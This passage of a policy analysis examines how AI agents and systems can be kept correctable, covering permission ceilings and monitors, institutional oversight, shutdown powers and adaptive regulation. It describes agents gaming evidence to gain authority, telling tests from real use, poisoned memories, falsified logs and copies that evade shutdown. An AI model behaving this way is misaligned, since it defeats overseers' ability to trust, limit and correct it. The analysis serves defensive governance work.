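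A retailer could follow this rule for tools, which rarely change. But it could not suspend the agent every time the agent wrote a note, so the list would have to allow ordinary notes and exclude those from outside sources. That would catch the supplier's email but miss a note like the one about skimming novels and hating queues, which came from an employee and looked harmless. The retailer would still need to test the agent regularly with its real memories.

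Cutting an agent's authority halfway through a task can do harm. Suppose the agent has paid 60 of 100 invoices when its permissions are cut. The gate refuses the other 40, and a clerk who restarts the whole batch pays 60 suppliers twice. A better policy would let the payment in progress finish, hold the rest for a clerk and record which invoices have been paid. ACCA can hold an action as well as refuse it, but its prototype uses one version number for all of an agent's permissions, so cutting one also cancels waiting approvals for unrelated actions. Shajari leaves the recovery of half-finished transactions to future research.

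### Misleading evidence and late alarms

An agent may be able to influence the evidence used to set its authority. If a low error rate earns the payment agent a higher limit, it could improve its record by paying the easy invoices and passing the hard ones to clerks. Training that rewards a good record is enough to cause this, even without deceit. Shajari acknowledges that an agent able to tell a test from ordinary use could produce evidence that is authentic and current but still misleading. Britto raises a similar problem with software, where the same model may write the code, the tests and the simulation, and make the same mistake in all three.

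Zhang and Zhang therefore treat the ceiling as the only real security guarantee unless some of the evidence comes from a source the agent cannot influence. If the system proposes permissions $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ and the ceiling is $B$, the agent receives only what the two have in common:

$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

They prove that the agent's actions then stay within the ceiling, whatever evidence it produces. The proof assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor, that the monitor never underestimates what an action will do, that the agent cannot tamper with the monitor, and that any helper agents stay within the same limits. The proof is about a formal model, and real software may not meet all of these assumptions. Still, the result suggests that the finance director should choose a ceiling whose worst outcome the retailer could survive even if all the favourable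 evidence were wrong.

The ceiling also has to allow for harm done before anyone notices a problem. ACCA's version numbers catch outdated approvals only after the software learns of a change. Even then, the gate cannot recall a payment that the bank has accepted. Checking just before sending a payment narrows the gap, but closing it would need the bank's own system to check the version number too. If the agent makes 40 payments a day, averaging \$600, and the alarm comes after three days, the payments at risk total

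$$40 \times \$600 \times 3 = \$72{,}000$$

A limit on each payment does not prevent this. If the retailer can bear a loss of \$12,000 and expects to take three days to notice a fault, it should cap the agent's total payments at \$4,000 a day.

A more sensitive alarm would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. Someone who wanted to disrupt the retailer could send suspicious invoices until the agent lost its authority and suppliers went unpaid. Shajari recommends asking for confirmation when a signal is ambiguous and acting at once on clear evidence of tampering. The retailer could hold large payments for an hour on the first warning, since a short delay would do little harm, and suspend the payment agent only after a clerk has confirmed the problem.

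## Which institutions would keep correction possible?

Automatic limits on an agent's permissions give people more time, but someone must still decide what to do next, and the work has to continue in the meantime. Several proposals therefore concern the organisations that buy, supervise and switch off AI systems, and would apply regardless of how a particular system behaves.

### Evidence that reaches a decision, and a way out

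Authoritative corrigibility is Tran's institutional counterpart to corrigibility in machines. It requires that people can put evidence on record and that the evidence reaches a responsible authority. That authority must give a reasoned answer that others can review, and must have the practical power to carry out its decision. It may decide to keep the system, as long as it records its reasons and can reconsider. An advisory panel does not meet these conditions if its findings never reach the people who control the contract.

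Tran pairs this with retained option value, which is how far an institution can still change course in practice after committing its resources. A hospital might keep the ability to modify its system, switch suppliers, return to a simpler process, or drop the AI application while keeping the service running.

An institution can have either oversight of an AI system or a workable alternative to it without having the other. Tran imagines a hospital whose oversight committee can order a system's suspension, but which has no safe way to run the service without it. Another hospital could easily move to a different system, but nobody there has to consider a well-founded complaint. Both hospitals are stuck with a faulty system, and a stronger committee would help only the second.

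### A benefits office with a faulty system

Suppose a city's benefits office has bought an AI system that assesses claims for help with rent. A caseworker notices that it keeps turning down people with irregular earnings. Tran's conditions translate into arrangements like these:

| Need | What the office could arrange | Weak evidence that it works | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A route for evidence | Staff and claimants can report faults, and the contract gives the office access to the system's logs | A complaints address | Records that follow a complaint to a decision |
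| An authority that must answer | A named manager replies in writing within ten working days, and someone outside the team can reopen the case | An advisory board | Written replies, including refusals with reasons |
| Power to act | The office may suspend the system or refuse an update without paying a penalty | A right to terminate the contract | A suspension that staff have carried out |
| A usable alternative | Data export, trained staff and a manual process | A list of other suppliers | A tested export, a funded continuity plan and staff who can still do the work |

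The office should settle most of this before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier. Otherwise, the supplier may refuse access to the logs, claiming they contain trade secrets. Tran suggests buying high-impact systems in stages, with baseline measurements, panels of affected people, adversarial testing, an appeal route and credible exit conditions. A domestic supplier may be just as hard to leave as a foreign one, so choosing one is no substitute for these safeguards.

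The contract should also require the supplier to export claims, past decisions and settings in a format another company can read. If the system keeps notes, the export should keep them separate from the claim records, so that a replacement system doesn't have to inherit them.

How many staff the office needs depends on how long a move would take. Let $a$ be the number of claims that arrive each week, $m$ the number staff can decide by hand, $T$ the weeks needed to install a replacement and $B$ the largest backlog the office can tolerate. The backlog stays within that limit if

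$$m \ge a - \frac{B}{T}$$

An office that receives 2,000 claims a week and can tolerate a backlog of 4,000 needs enough staff to decide 1,750 claims a week by hand during a 16-week move. If rehearsal cuts the move to five weeks, it needs enough staff for only 1,200 a week. Spending on export tests can therefore replace some of the spending on spare staff. The formula assumes that staff work at full speed from the first day, so the office should time the manual process during rehearsals.

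Tran accepts that retained staff, migration tests and fallbacks reduce efficiency in the short term. Croy's old question about how much efficiency to give up for flexibility therefore remains, but the office can at least rank its systems by how serious the consequences would be if each one stopped. For example, a tool that schedules park mowing hardly needs a fallback.

The reasoning behind the proposal is stronger than the evidence for it. Tran derived the conditions from 72 references, chosen for their relevance, and says that nobody has established whether each condition is necessary. Researchers could test this by following complaints through similar agencies, from the first report to the final decision, including cases in which the agency examined the complaint and kept the system. A change of supplier is weak evidence of correction by itself, since the old supplier may have raised its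 prices.

### Limits on irreversible actions

The benefits office can reverse a wrong refusal in its database, but a tenant evicted in the meantime may not get their home back. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) argue that AI safety should focus on this kind of harm. In their view, nobody can prove that an advanced system will always be right, so institutions should ensure that no single opaque point of failure can trigger irreversible harm. They compare this with nuclear command and aviation procedures, which spread critical decisions over several checks.

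They propose three limits on AI systems:

- An AI system has no authority to carry out irreversible decisions.
- It does not directly control critical resources, such as weapons, energy controls, large computing clusters or privileged passwords.
- It cannot expand its own permissions or capacity beyond a small, fixed rate without outside approval.

Under the first limit, the office's system could recommend stopping a tenant's payments, but a caseworker would have to order it.

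Shu and Wei support the limits with a formal model. It gives every person, institution and AI system a score for control:

$$\text{control} = \lambda\,\iota\,\rho\,\varphi$$

Here $\lambda$ is how often it makes decisions, $\iota$ is their average impact, and $\rho$ is the number of places where each decision takes effect. The last term, $\varphi$, is the share of decisions it may carry out without substantive reversal from outside. The main theorem is that if AI systems stay within the three limits, a human institution will always have the highest score.

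The proof doesn't establish this, because the limits don't cap the number of reversible decisions. Suppose a city council makes one decision a week with an impact of 1,000, and no outside body reverses it. In the same week, an AI system makes 100,000 reversible decisions with an impact of 0.1 each, and half of them take effect without outside reversal. If both have a reach of one, the council scores 1,000 and the AI system scores 5,000 while staying within the limits. If only irreversible decisions count, the AI system scores zero by assumption, and the theorem adds nothing to the rule it is supposed to justify.

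The paper contains no data either. Shu and Wei say that researchers still need to calibrate the model in particular sectors, for example by measuring how often staff override actions that AI tools initiate. The best argument for their rule is simpler than the theorem. If each action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss in a million actions is

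$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

An error rate that looks negligible for one action can be unacceptable for a system that acts all day. This is a reason to have a separate check on the few actions that nobody can undo.

But someone must first identify those actions, and they are not always obvious. Stopping a rent payment looks reversible, but the landlord may act before payments resume. The retailer's agent that emailed the payroll file was using an ordinary email tool. Human approval can also become a formality. A caseworker who has to approve 300 proposals in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each. Shu and Wei warn about this, and about organisations that weaken their limits in small steps, each of which saves money.

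### Detecting and declaring a loss of control

Shu and Wei count shutting down critical infrastructure as an irreversible decision, so an emergency order against an AI system may need as much care as the actions it would prevent. To detect emergencies in the first place, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose an international monitor with branches in several countries and funding from outside the AI industry. They identified 12 kinds of trace that an uncontrolled system might leave, based on a literature review and interviews with 14 experts. They would prioritise three: conversations in which users report deception or disobedience, unexpected connections or copies across cloud services, and differences between what a system tells its operators and what it does.

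The interviewees were most confident in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. An agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of these companies at each step of its reasoning, but one that runs entirely on its own hardware leaves much less for outsiders to see. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and they had no confirmed case on which to test their methods. A serious monitor would also need private records from the cloud companies.

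Governments have made more progress on reporting than on response. Under California's SB 53, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can submit them too (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). The Future Society, a non-profit that works on emergency preparedness, points out that no US federal plan covers what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

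Declaring an emergency requires a standard of evidence, which the current American proposals lack. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that published summaries of two of them refer to an "emergency" or a "serious and immediate danger" without specifying what evidence would qualify. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) partly addresses this by reserving more disruptive responses for more severe incidents. Its Class 2 measures include the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure over a wide area, which it considers justified only if the threat is worse than the catastrophe the shutdown would almost certainly cause.

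As a rough rule, a shutdown that costs $c$ and would prevent harm worth $H$ is worthwhile once the probability that the emergency is real exceeds $c/H$. If isolating one data centre costs \$2 million and could prevent \$100 million of harm, a 2 per cent probability is enough. A regional power cut that costs \$5 billion would not be worthwhile against the same threat, even if officials were certain it was real. Officials should therefore be able to order cheap, reversible steps on weak evidence, but need much stronger evidence for drastic ones.

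### Who can order a shutdown?

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible responses from least to most disruptive.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer or business using the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Voluntary disconnection and cancelling of passwords | Developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
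| Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| Shutdown of the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control |
| Compulsory disconnection from the internet | Network companies | Officials miss one of many connections, or lack clear legal authority |
| Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

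Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully shut down a data centre quickly. Cutting grid power may not be enough, because backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. If companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic option is a court order, which takes time. None of these measures will help if an agent can move to other computers faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

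The most instructive part of the paper is a scenario well short of a global catastrophe. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and gives its owner false logs. The original developer has no operational control over the agent and so cannot switch it off.

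The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, is the bill that deals most directly with shutdown (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. But the bill would not clearly cover a dangerous version run by another firm, because a duty on the original developer is of little use in that case.

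Two other federal proposals followed. In September, Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In November, three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). California's state government also recommended a power to order an immediate shutdown, and the governor-elect intends to pursue that power with the legislature from January. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

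China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing gives officials a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that they could stop a particular system.

Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends using existing bodies for incidents that cross borders, because they can act within their mandates without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

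### Rehearsing the response

An untested emergency plan, like an untested fallback, may not work when it is needed. RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises called Day After AGI, which simulate a meeting of the most senior US national security officials. Participants receive an acute crisis scenario linked to advanced AI and recommend a government response.

Such meetings rehearse the decision, but most failures on the ladder occur afterwards. A fuller exercise would include the developer, a cloud company, a data centre operator, a judge and the electricity utility. The organisers could hide a harmless test agent on several rented servers and measure the time from the first warning until the last copy stops. Bureau of AI recommends that companies do something similar on a smaller scale, by recording who can disable each important system, how long it takes and what else breaks.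 Some scenarios should be false alarms, so that officials also practise deciding not to act.

### Microsoft, the British government and the case for resilience

Microsoft wants the models themselves to cooperate with correction. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal reported that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and that a revised version should guide development from 2027. A written requirement is not evidence that a model will meet it. If the training works, it would remove one obstacle to a shutdown, but it would not help people find a model's copies or continue its work without it.

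The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's position that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)).

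International rules would address a weakness in national powers, because an agent can use computers in another country. But the Compact is still a proposal, and agreement on a principle would not give any official the power to enforce it. Britain has decided to prioritise the international agreement over its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the government's AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

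In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for institutional reform and regard societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. Jackson (2026), writing at RAND in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, reaches a similar view because damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem.

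Unlike a shutdown power, resilience still works when nobody can find or recall the system. A hospital with paper procedures and offline backups can keep treating patients whether an open-weight model, a criminal or a failed update caused the disruption. This preparation also makes a shutdown less disruptive, so officials are more likely to order one when they should. But if institutions change slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues themselves argue, they may also be slow to build these defences. And no amount of preparation will help much against harm that is both very large and irreversible.

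### Can officials abuse a power to correct AI?

The strongest objection to all these powers is that their holders may misuse them. An official could shut down a company's model to punish its owners or help a competitor. A government that can order changes to a model used by millions of people could influence what they read about an election. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of AI catastrophe may make emergency powers routine before any emergency has occurred. A remote shutdown mechanism would also attract attackers, because anyone who gained control of it could disable the model in every hospital that uses it.

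Concentrating power over AI in the federal government is a related problem. According to Stan, the Senate draft that would let federal officials block models would also override state AI laws. If those officials ignored a danger or used their power for political ends, states would be less able to respond. The SAFE AI Act would instead set a minimum standard and let states adopt stronger protections.

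However, the danger exists even without a public power, because developers can already withdraw a model overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The choice is therefore partly about whether companies alone should hold this power.

A common reply is to require several people to approve an order. Suppose each of three officials would approve 90 per cent of justified shutdowns and 20 per cent of unjustified ones, and that they judge independently:

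| Who must approve | Justified orders approved | Unjustified orders approved |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 20% |
| Any two of the three | 97% | 10% |
| All three | 73% | 0.8% |

Requiring two of three officials to approve a shutdown prevents more abuse than relying on one official, and it blocks fewer warranted shutdowns. Requiring all three prevents nearly all abuse but would block more than a quarter of warranted shutdowns. The calculation assumes that the officials decide independently, which the Kill Switch Act does not ensure. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two colleagues, but they have no veto, and the president can dismiss all three. An independent regulator or a judge would be a better second signatory.

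Courts offer another safeguard. A law could let an emergency order take effect at once but expire after three days unless a judge extends it, so officials would not have to wait for a hearing while an agent spreads. But three days under such an order may be long enough to ruin a small company or disrupt a health service, and a later ruling cannot fully repair that harm. Judges may also have to rely on classified evidence from the government, or on logs that the AI system has falsified. Courts often defer to governments on national security, the reason officials would most likely give for an order.

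Officials could also be required to publish their reasons. This resembles Tran's condition of a reasoned response that others can review, and it would let outsiders compare one order with the next. But full publication might reveal a weakness that attackers could use, which would give officials grounds for delay. The White House has already kept its framework for testing frontier models secret. Published reasons can also be pretexts, and they restrain officials only if a court, a legislature or voters can act on them.

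These safeguards work better when the authority's power is narrow. An authority that can only suspend a system has less scope for abuse than one that can rewrite its behaviour, because a suspension is visible and officials can lift it. But lifting a suspension does not undo the harm to users who could not manage without the system. The benefits office's manual process would therefore protect claimants from a wrongful shutdown as well as from a faulty system.

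## Are rules designed for revision revised in practice?

Legislators are writing rules for AI agents and emergency shutdowns before anyone has much experience with either. Some of those rules will turn out to be wrong, so many proposals count on officials to update them as evidence arrives. Paz, for instance, calls for provisional rules. Governments have promised this kind of updating in other fields for decades, which leaves a record of whether they followed through.

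### Planned adaptation

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use the term planned adaptation for programmes in which the government commits in advance to re-examine an existing rule from scratch and someone makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. The idea is also called planned adaptive regulation, and a 2016 conference covered in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) discussed adaptive approaches to self-driving cars and synthetic biology. In practice, it also matters that some body is bound to act on the evidence, even if only by explaining why the rule should stay as it is, though this isn't part of McCray's definition.

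McCray and colleagues collected 32 US initiatives that were supposed to revisit existing rules, mostly in environment, health and safety. They found only five that had both gathered evidence and made more than minor changes to rules. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the reviews had taken place, or because the changes were minor. This group included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies did only one of the two, either changing rules or gathering evidence. The highway safety regulator, for example, published studies of its own past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

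The researchers found their candidates informally, partly by asking lawyers and officials, so five out of 32 is not a rate for all regulation. The share among ordinary rules is presumably lower, because the researchers were looking for programmes known for reviewing rules.

The most developed of the five covers air pollution. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. Outside scientists check the EPA's summary of the evidence before policy officials decide whether to recommend a change. For airborne particles, Congress also paid for ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. The particle standard first covered all suspended particles, then those under 10 micrometres and later those under 2.5, as studies linked the smaller ones most strongly to disease. But the EPA fell behind the five-year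 schedule, and several reviews began only after opponents sued to enforce the deadline and courts ordered the EPA to act.

In air safety, revision works without a schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident, and Congress made it independent in 1975 after a controversy over faulty cargo doors. It has made over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have carried out more than 80 per cent of them. Two of the five programmes cover nutrition. Experts used to update the human nutrition standards about every five years, but reviews became irregular after the programme lost its core funding in 1995.

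McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted a system for revising its own rules. Some officials said their budgets barely covered writing new rules. An agency that changes its mind may also look weak, and a rule that may soon disappear is harder to enforce. But treating a rule as permanent gives researchers and their funders little reason to study whether it works.

### Medicines sold before the trials finish

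Accelerated approval in the United States is a closer parallel to many AI proposals, because officials revise permission for a particular product. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

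Many of these trials ran late. The US health department's inspector general reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* that the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had unfinished trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials between five and nearly twelve years late. Public insurance programmes spent more than \$18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

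The inspector general's figure of 34 per cent leaves out trials that finished late. Eglovitch (2023), in *Study: Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals are late*, reports on research that included them. Of 177 trials for approvals granted between 2012 and mid-2021, 54 per cent missed their due date.

Withdrawing an approved use of a cancer drug typically took years. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed 167 such uses. By August 2024, the FDA had fully approved 102 of them, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still waiting. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years overall, and 7.3 years where the confirmatory trial had not begun when the FDA granted accelerated approval.

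A companion study, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), found that full approval took a median of 2.8 years if the trial was already under way and 5.6 years if it was not. Companies may start sooner on drugs they expect to succeed, so the early start may not explain the whole difference. But starting early could plausibly speed up approval, because patients have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug from their doctor.

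### What the 2022 reform changed

Congress reformed the FDA's accelerated approval system in December 2022, after the agency had approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm on weak evidence and three of its advisers had resigned. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and it can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval. Companies must report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. Failing to pursue a required trial diligently became a prohibited act, as Covington's *Return of the UFA Riders* (2022) explains.

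The revision of the rules was itself slow. A scandal prompted it 30 years after the programme began. The law gave the FDA until June 2024 to issue guidance on matters including the new withdrawal procedure, but the draft came nearly six months late, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anything Worth Doing Is Worth Doing Right* (2024). That guidance, FDA's *Accelerated Approval* (2024), was still marked as a draft in April 2026.

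Contested withdrawals may have become faster since the reform, but there are too few cases to establish a trend. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, count three cases in which a company fought the FDA's proposal to withdraw approval. The two before the reform took 11 and 30 months, and the one after it took seven.

In one cited analysis, the average time to withdrawal for cancer drugs fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. The reform cannot explain most of this fall, because it came near the end of the second period. If the periods refer to the year of approval, part of the fall is also automatic, since a drug approved in 2020 cannot yet have lasted nine years. In the inspector general's data, half of all withdrawals since 1992 came between January 2021 and the report's cut-off in 2022, before the reform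 passed. The FDA, under heavy criticism, seems to have begun using powers it already had.

The decisions remain difficult despite new powers. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease in children, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. The FDA gave it full approval for some patients anyway and extended accelerated approval to others. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency went outside its normal procedure to demand a halt to shipments. Parents protested, and the FDA let treatment resume for children who could still walk. OpenAI met similar resistance when it removed GPT-4o, though much less was at stake.

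### What carries over to AI

| Feature of accelerated approval | Possible equivalent for AI | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up trial under way before approval | A study of early users that begins before general release | No authority can refuse the release of a general-purpose model |
| Progress reports every 180 days | Regular reports on incidents, drift and the state of the study | An agent's memory can change a great deal in 180 days |
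| An agreed outcome, such as survival | The error rate in one defined job, such as assessing rent claims | A general assistant has no single outcome to measure |
| Approval for a particular disease | Permission for a particular use | An agent may move from one use to another by itself |
| One company controls supply | The provider runs the system on its own servers | Nobody can recall open weights |

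The early start is the most useful feature to copy. Once most people in an office use an AI system, researchers will struggle to find a comparison group of people who don't, just as drug companies struggle to recruit patients. A staged release would help, because the people who don't yet have access can serve as the comparison group.

The biggest difference between drugs and AI systems is how fast they change. A drug's molecule stays the same during a trial, so the results of a three-year trial still apply to what patients are taking. If a three-year study had begun when GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model, its results would have described a model that most users no longer had. AI studies therefore need to be shorter, or to measure something that stays relevant across versions, such as how well staff catch the system's mistakes.

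### The AI Act's powers of revision

The EU AI Act was designed to be updated. Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. Providers' monitoring and incident reports should supply some of the evidence. However, the Commission has to propose amendments only "if necessary".

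The Commission can make some changes through delegated acts, which don't need a new law. For instance, it can add or remove high-risk uses and update the threshold for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block such a change within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes. Otherwise, the power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically.

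These powers don't cover the dates when the Act's duties begin, so changing those dates took a full amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products from August 2027 to August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses would have applied.

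The Omnibus also tightened some rules and loosened others. It banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without consent, a use that had spread since the Act passed. It also allowed the AI Office to inspect premises and impose daily penalties on the companies it supervises. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but they must still take measures to support that understanding. The Commission can no longer set a binding template for monitoring plans and will instead publish a voluntary one by September 2027.

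### Was the delay sensible?

The official case for postponement is that the duties would have begun before anyone was ready, because the technical standards and the national authorities were both late. A recruitment company would have had to guess what counted as adequate accuracy, and might have had to redo the work once the standards came out. The burden would have fallen mainly on companies that tried to comply, since few countries had anyone to enforce the rules against the others. On this view, legislators learned that a timetable was unrealistic and corrected it while leaving most of the duties intact.

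However, they had learned only about preparation for the rules. No high-risk duty had applied yet, so nobody could know whether the duties protected job applicants or whether their burdens outweighed their benefits. In McCray's terms, the delay looks closer to changing without learning. It also reduces what officials can learn by the evaluation due in August 2029, when they will have 20 months of experience with the listed uses instead of 36, and 12 months with products instead of 24.

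The delay has a more lasting effect because it also postponed the cut-off date for exempting older systems. The Act has always exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The Omnibus also makes clear that one unit sold before the cut-off exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A vendor that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to private companies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

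This gives the vendor a reason not to improve the tool, since a significant redesign would end the exemption. It also works poorly for persistent agents, because an agent's behaviour may change a great deal as it accumulates memories even though its design, at least on a natural reading, stays the same.

Postponing duties that depended on missing standards was reasonable. Extending the exemption is harder to justify, because a system sold during the delay could have been required to comply once the standards were ready. The delay also gave companies more time because public bodies had missed their deadlines, even if the companies had done nothing to prepare. Companies may wait again if they expect a second postponement, and they would have some reason to expect one because most of the standards are still missing.

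### What a later government could do with the rules

Officials who can revise a rule in response to evidence can also revise it for political reasons, and a later government inherits the procedures its predecessors built. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) analyses a related danger in governments' own use of AI. An agency needs fixed criteria, records and repeatable checks to make AI decisions legally defensible. These help overseers catch violations, but they also show insiders exactly what will pass the checks.

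In Peterson's formal model, lawmakers first set the safeguards, then agencies adopt AI under pressure to modernise, and finally a new government takes over. With probability $\delta$, that government is autocratic and wants to abuse its powers while appearing to obey the law. Some actions are clearly legal and some clearly illegal, but many are contested, and the review system has to mark each contested action "pass" or "flag". Peterson calls the resulting boundary the "alignment surface".

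Suppose officials want to penalise a political opponent's business, and each rewording of their justification has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing an automated review. If they can try 20 times, their chance of success is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

With a limit of three attempts, it is 27 per cent. In a traditional agency, the officials would have to persuade many human colleagues, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist.

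The model implies that, once an agency has deterred blatant violations, making its procedures more standardised and easier to audit can increase the risk of abuse. It also implies that a temporary push to adopt AI can leave a lasting vulnerability, because later governments find the new procedures hard to remove. These theoretical results identify conditions under which the danger would arise, but they don't show how often governments meet those conditions or how likely an autocratic successor is.

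The danger in Peterson's argument comes from stable criteria, so the argument is not an objection to flexible rules as such. Changing the criteria occasionally might even make them harder to exploit. But whoever controls the changes could rewrite the criteria instead of learning them. This is a reason to give another body a veto over revisions, as the AI Act does for delegated acts, and to record and limit repeated submissions.

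### Adaptability and legal certainty

Frequent revision also makes it riskier for honest companies to spend money on compliance. Suppose a company needs six years to recover what it spends on complying with a rule, and each review has a 20 per cent chance of overturning that rule. If reviews take place every two years, the rule has a $0.8^3$, or about 51 per cent, chance of surviving all three. If they take place every five years, the company faces only one review in that period, and the rule has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. Companies that expect the rule to change will delay spending on compliance, which leaves officials with less evidence about whether the rule works.

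Legislators can make revisable rules easier to plan for by setting the procedure for revision in advance and leaving the details open. A company can plan for a threshold that may change if it knows when the review will happen, what evidence will count and how much notice it will get. The Omnibus gave companies little of this certainty, since the final law arrived days before the original deadline.

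The American record supports collecting evidence before an activity is generally permitted, funding that work in advance, and assigning fact-finding and rule changes to different people. All five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified separated those roles. The record also supports letting outsiders force an overdue review, as the lawsuits against the EPA did. None of these features guarantees a good decision, and each makes regulation slower or more expensive, so they make most sense where the stakes are high and knowledge is changing quickly.

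The law should also specify what happens if the evidence or the review is late. Under accelerated approval, the drug normally stayed on sale, so delay favoured the company, whereas an approval that expires would make delay work against it. For protective duties, it is safer to have them begin on time by default, except those that regulators can show are unworkable. The EU could have applied this to the AI Act by requiring providers to keep basic logs and report serious incidents from August 2026, while postponing the accuracy tests that depended on missing standards.
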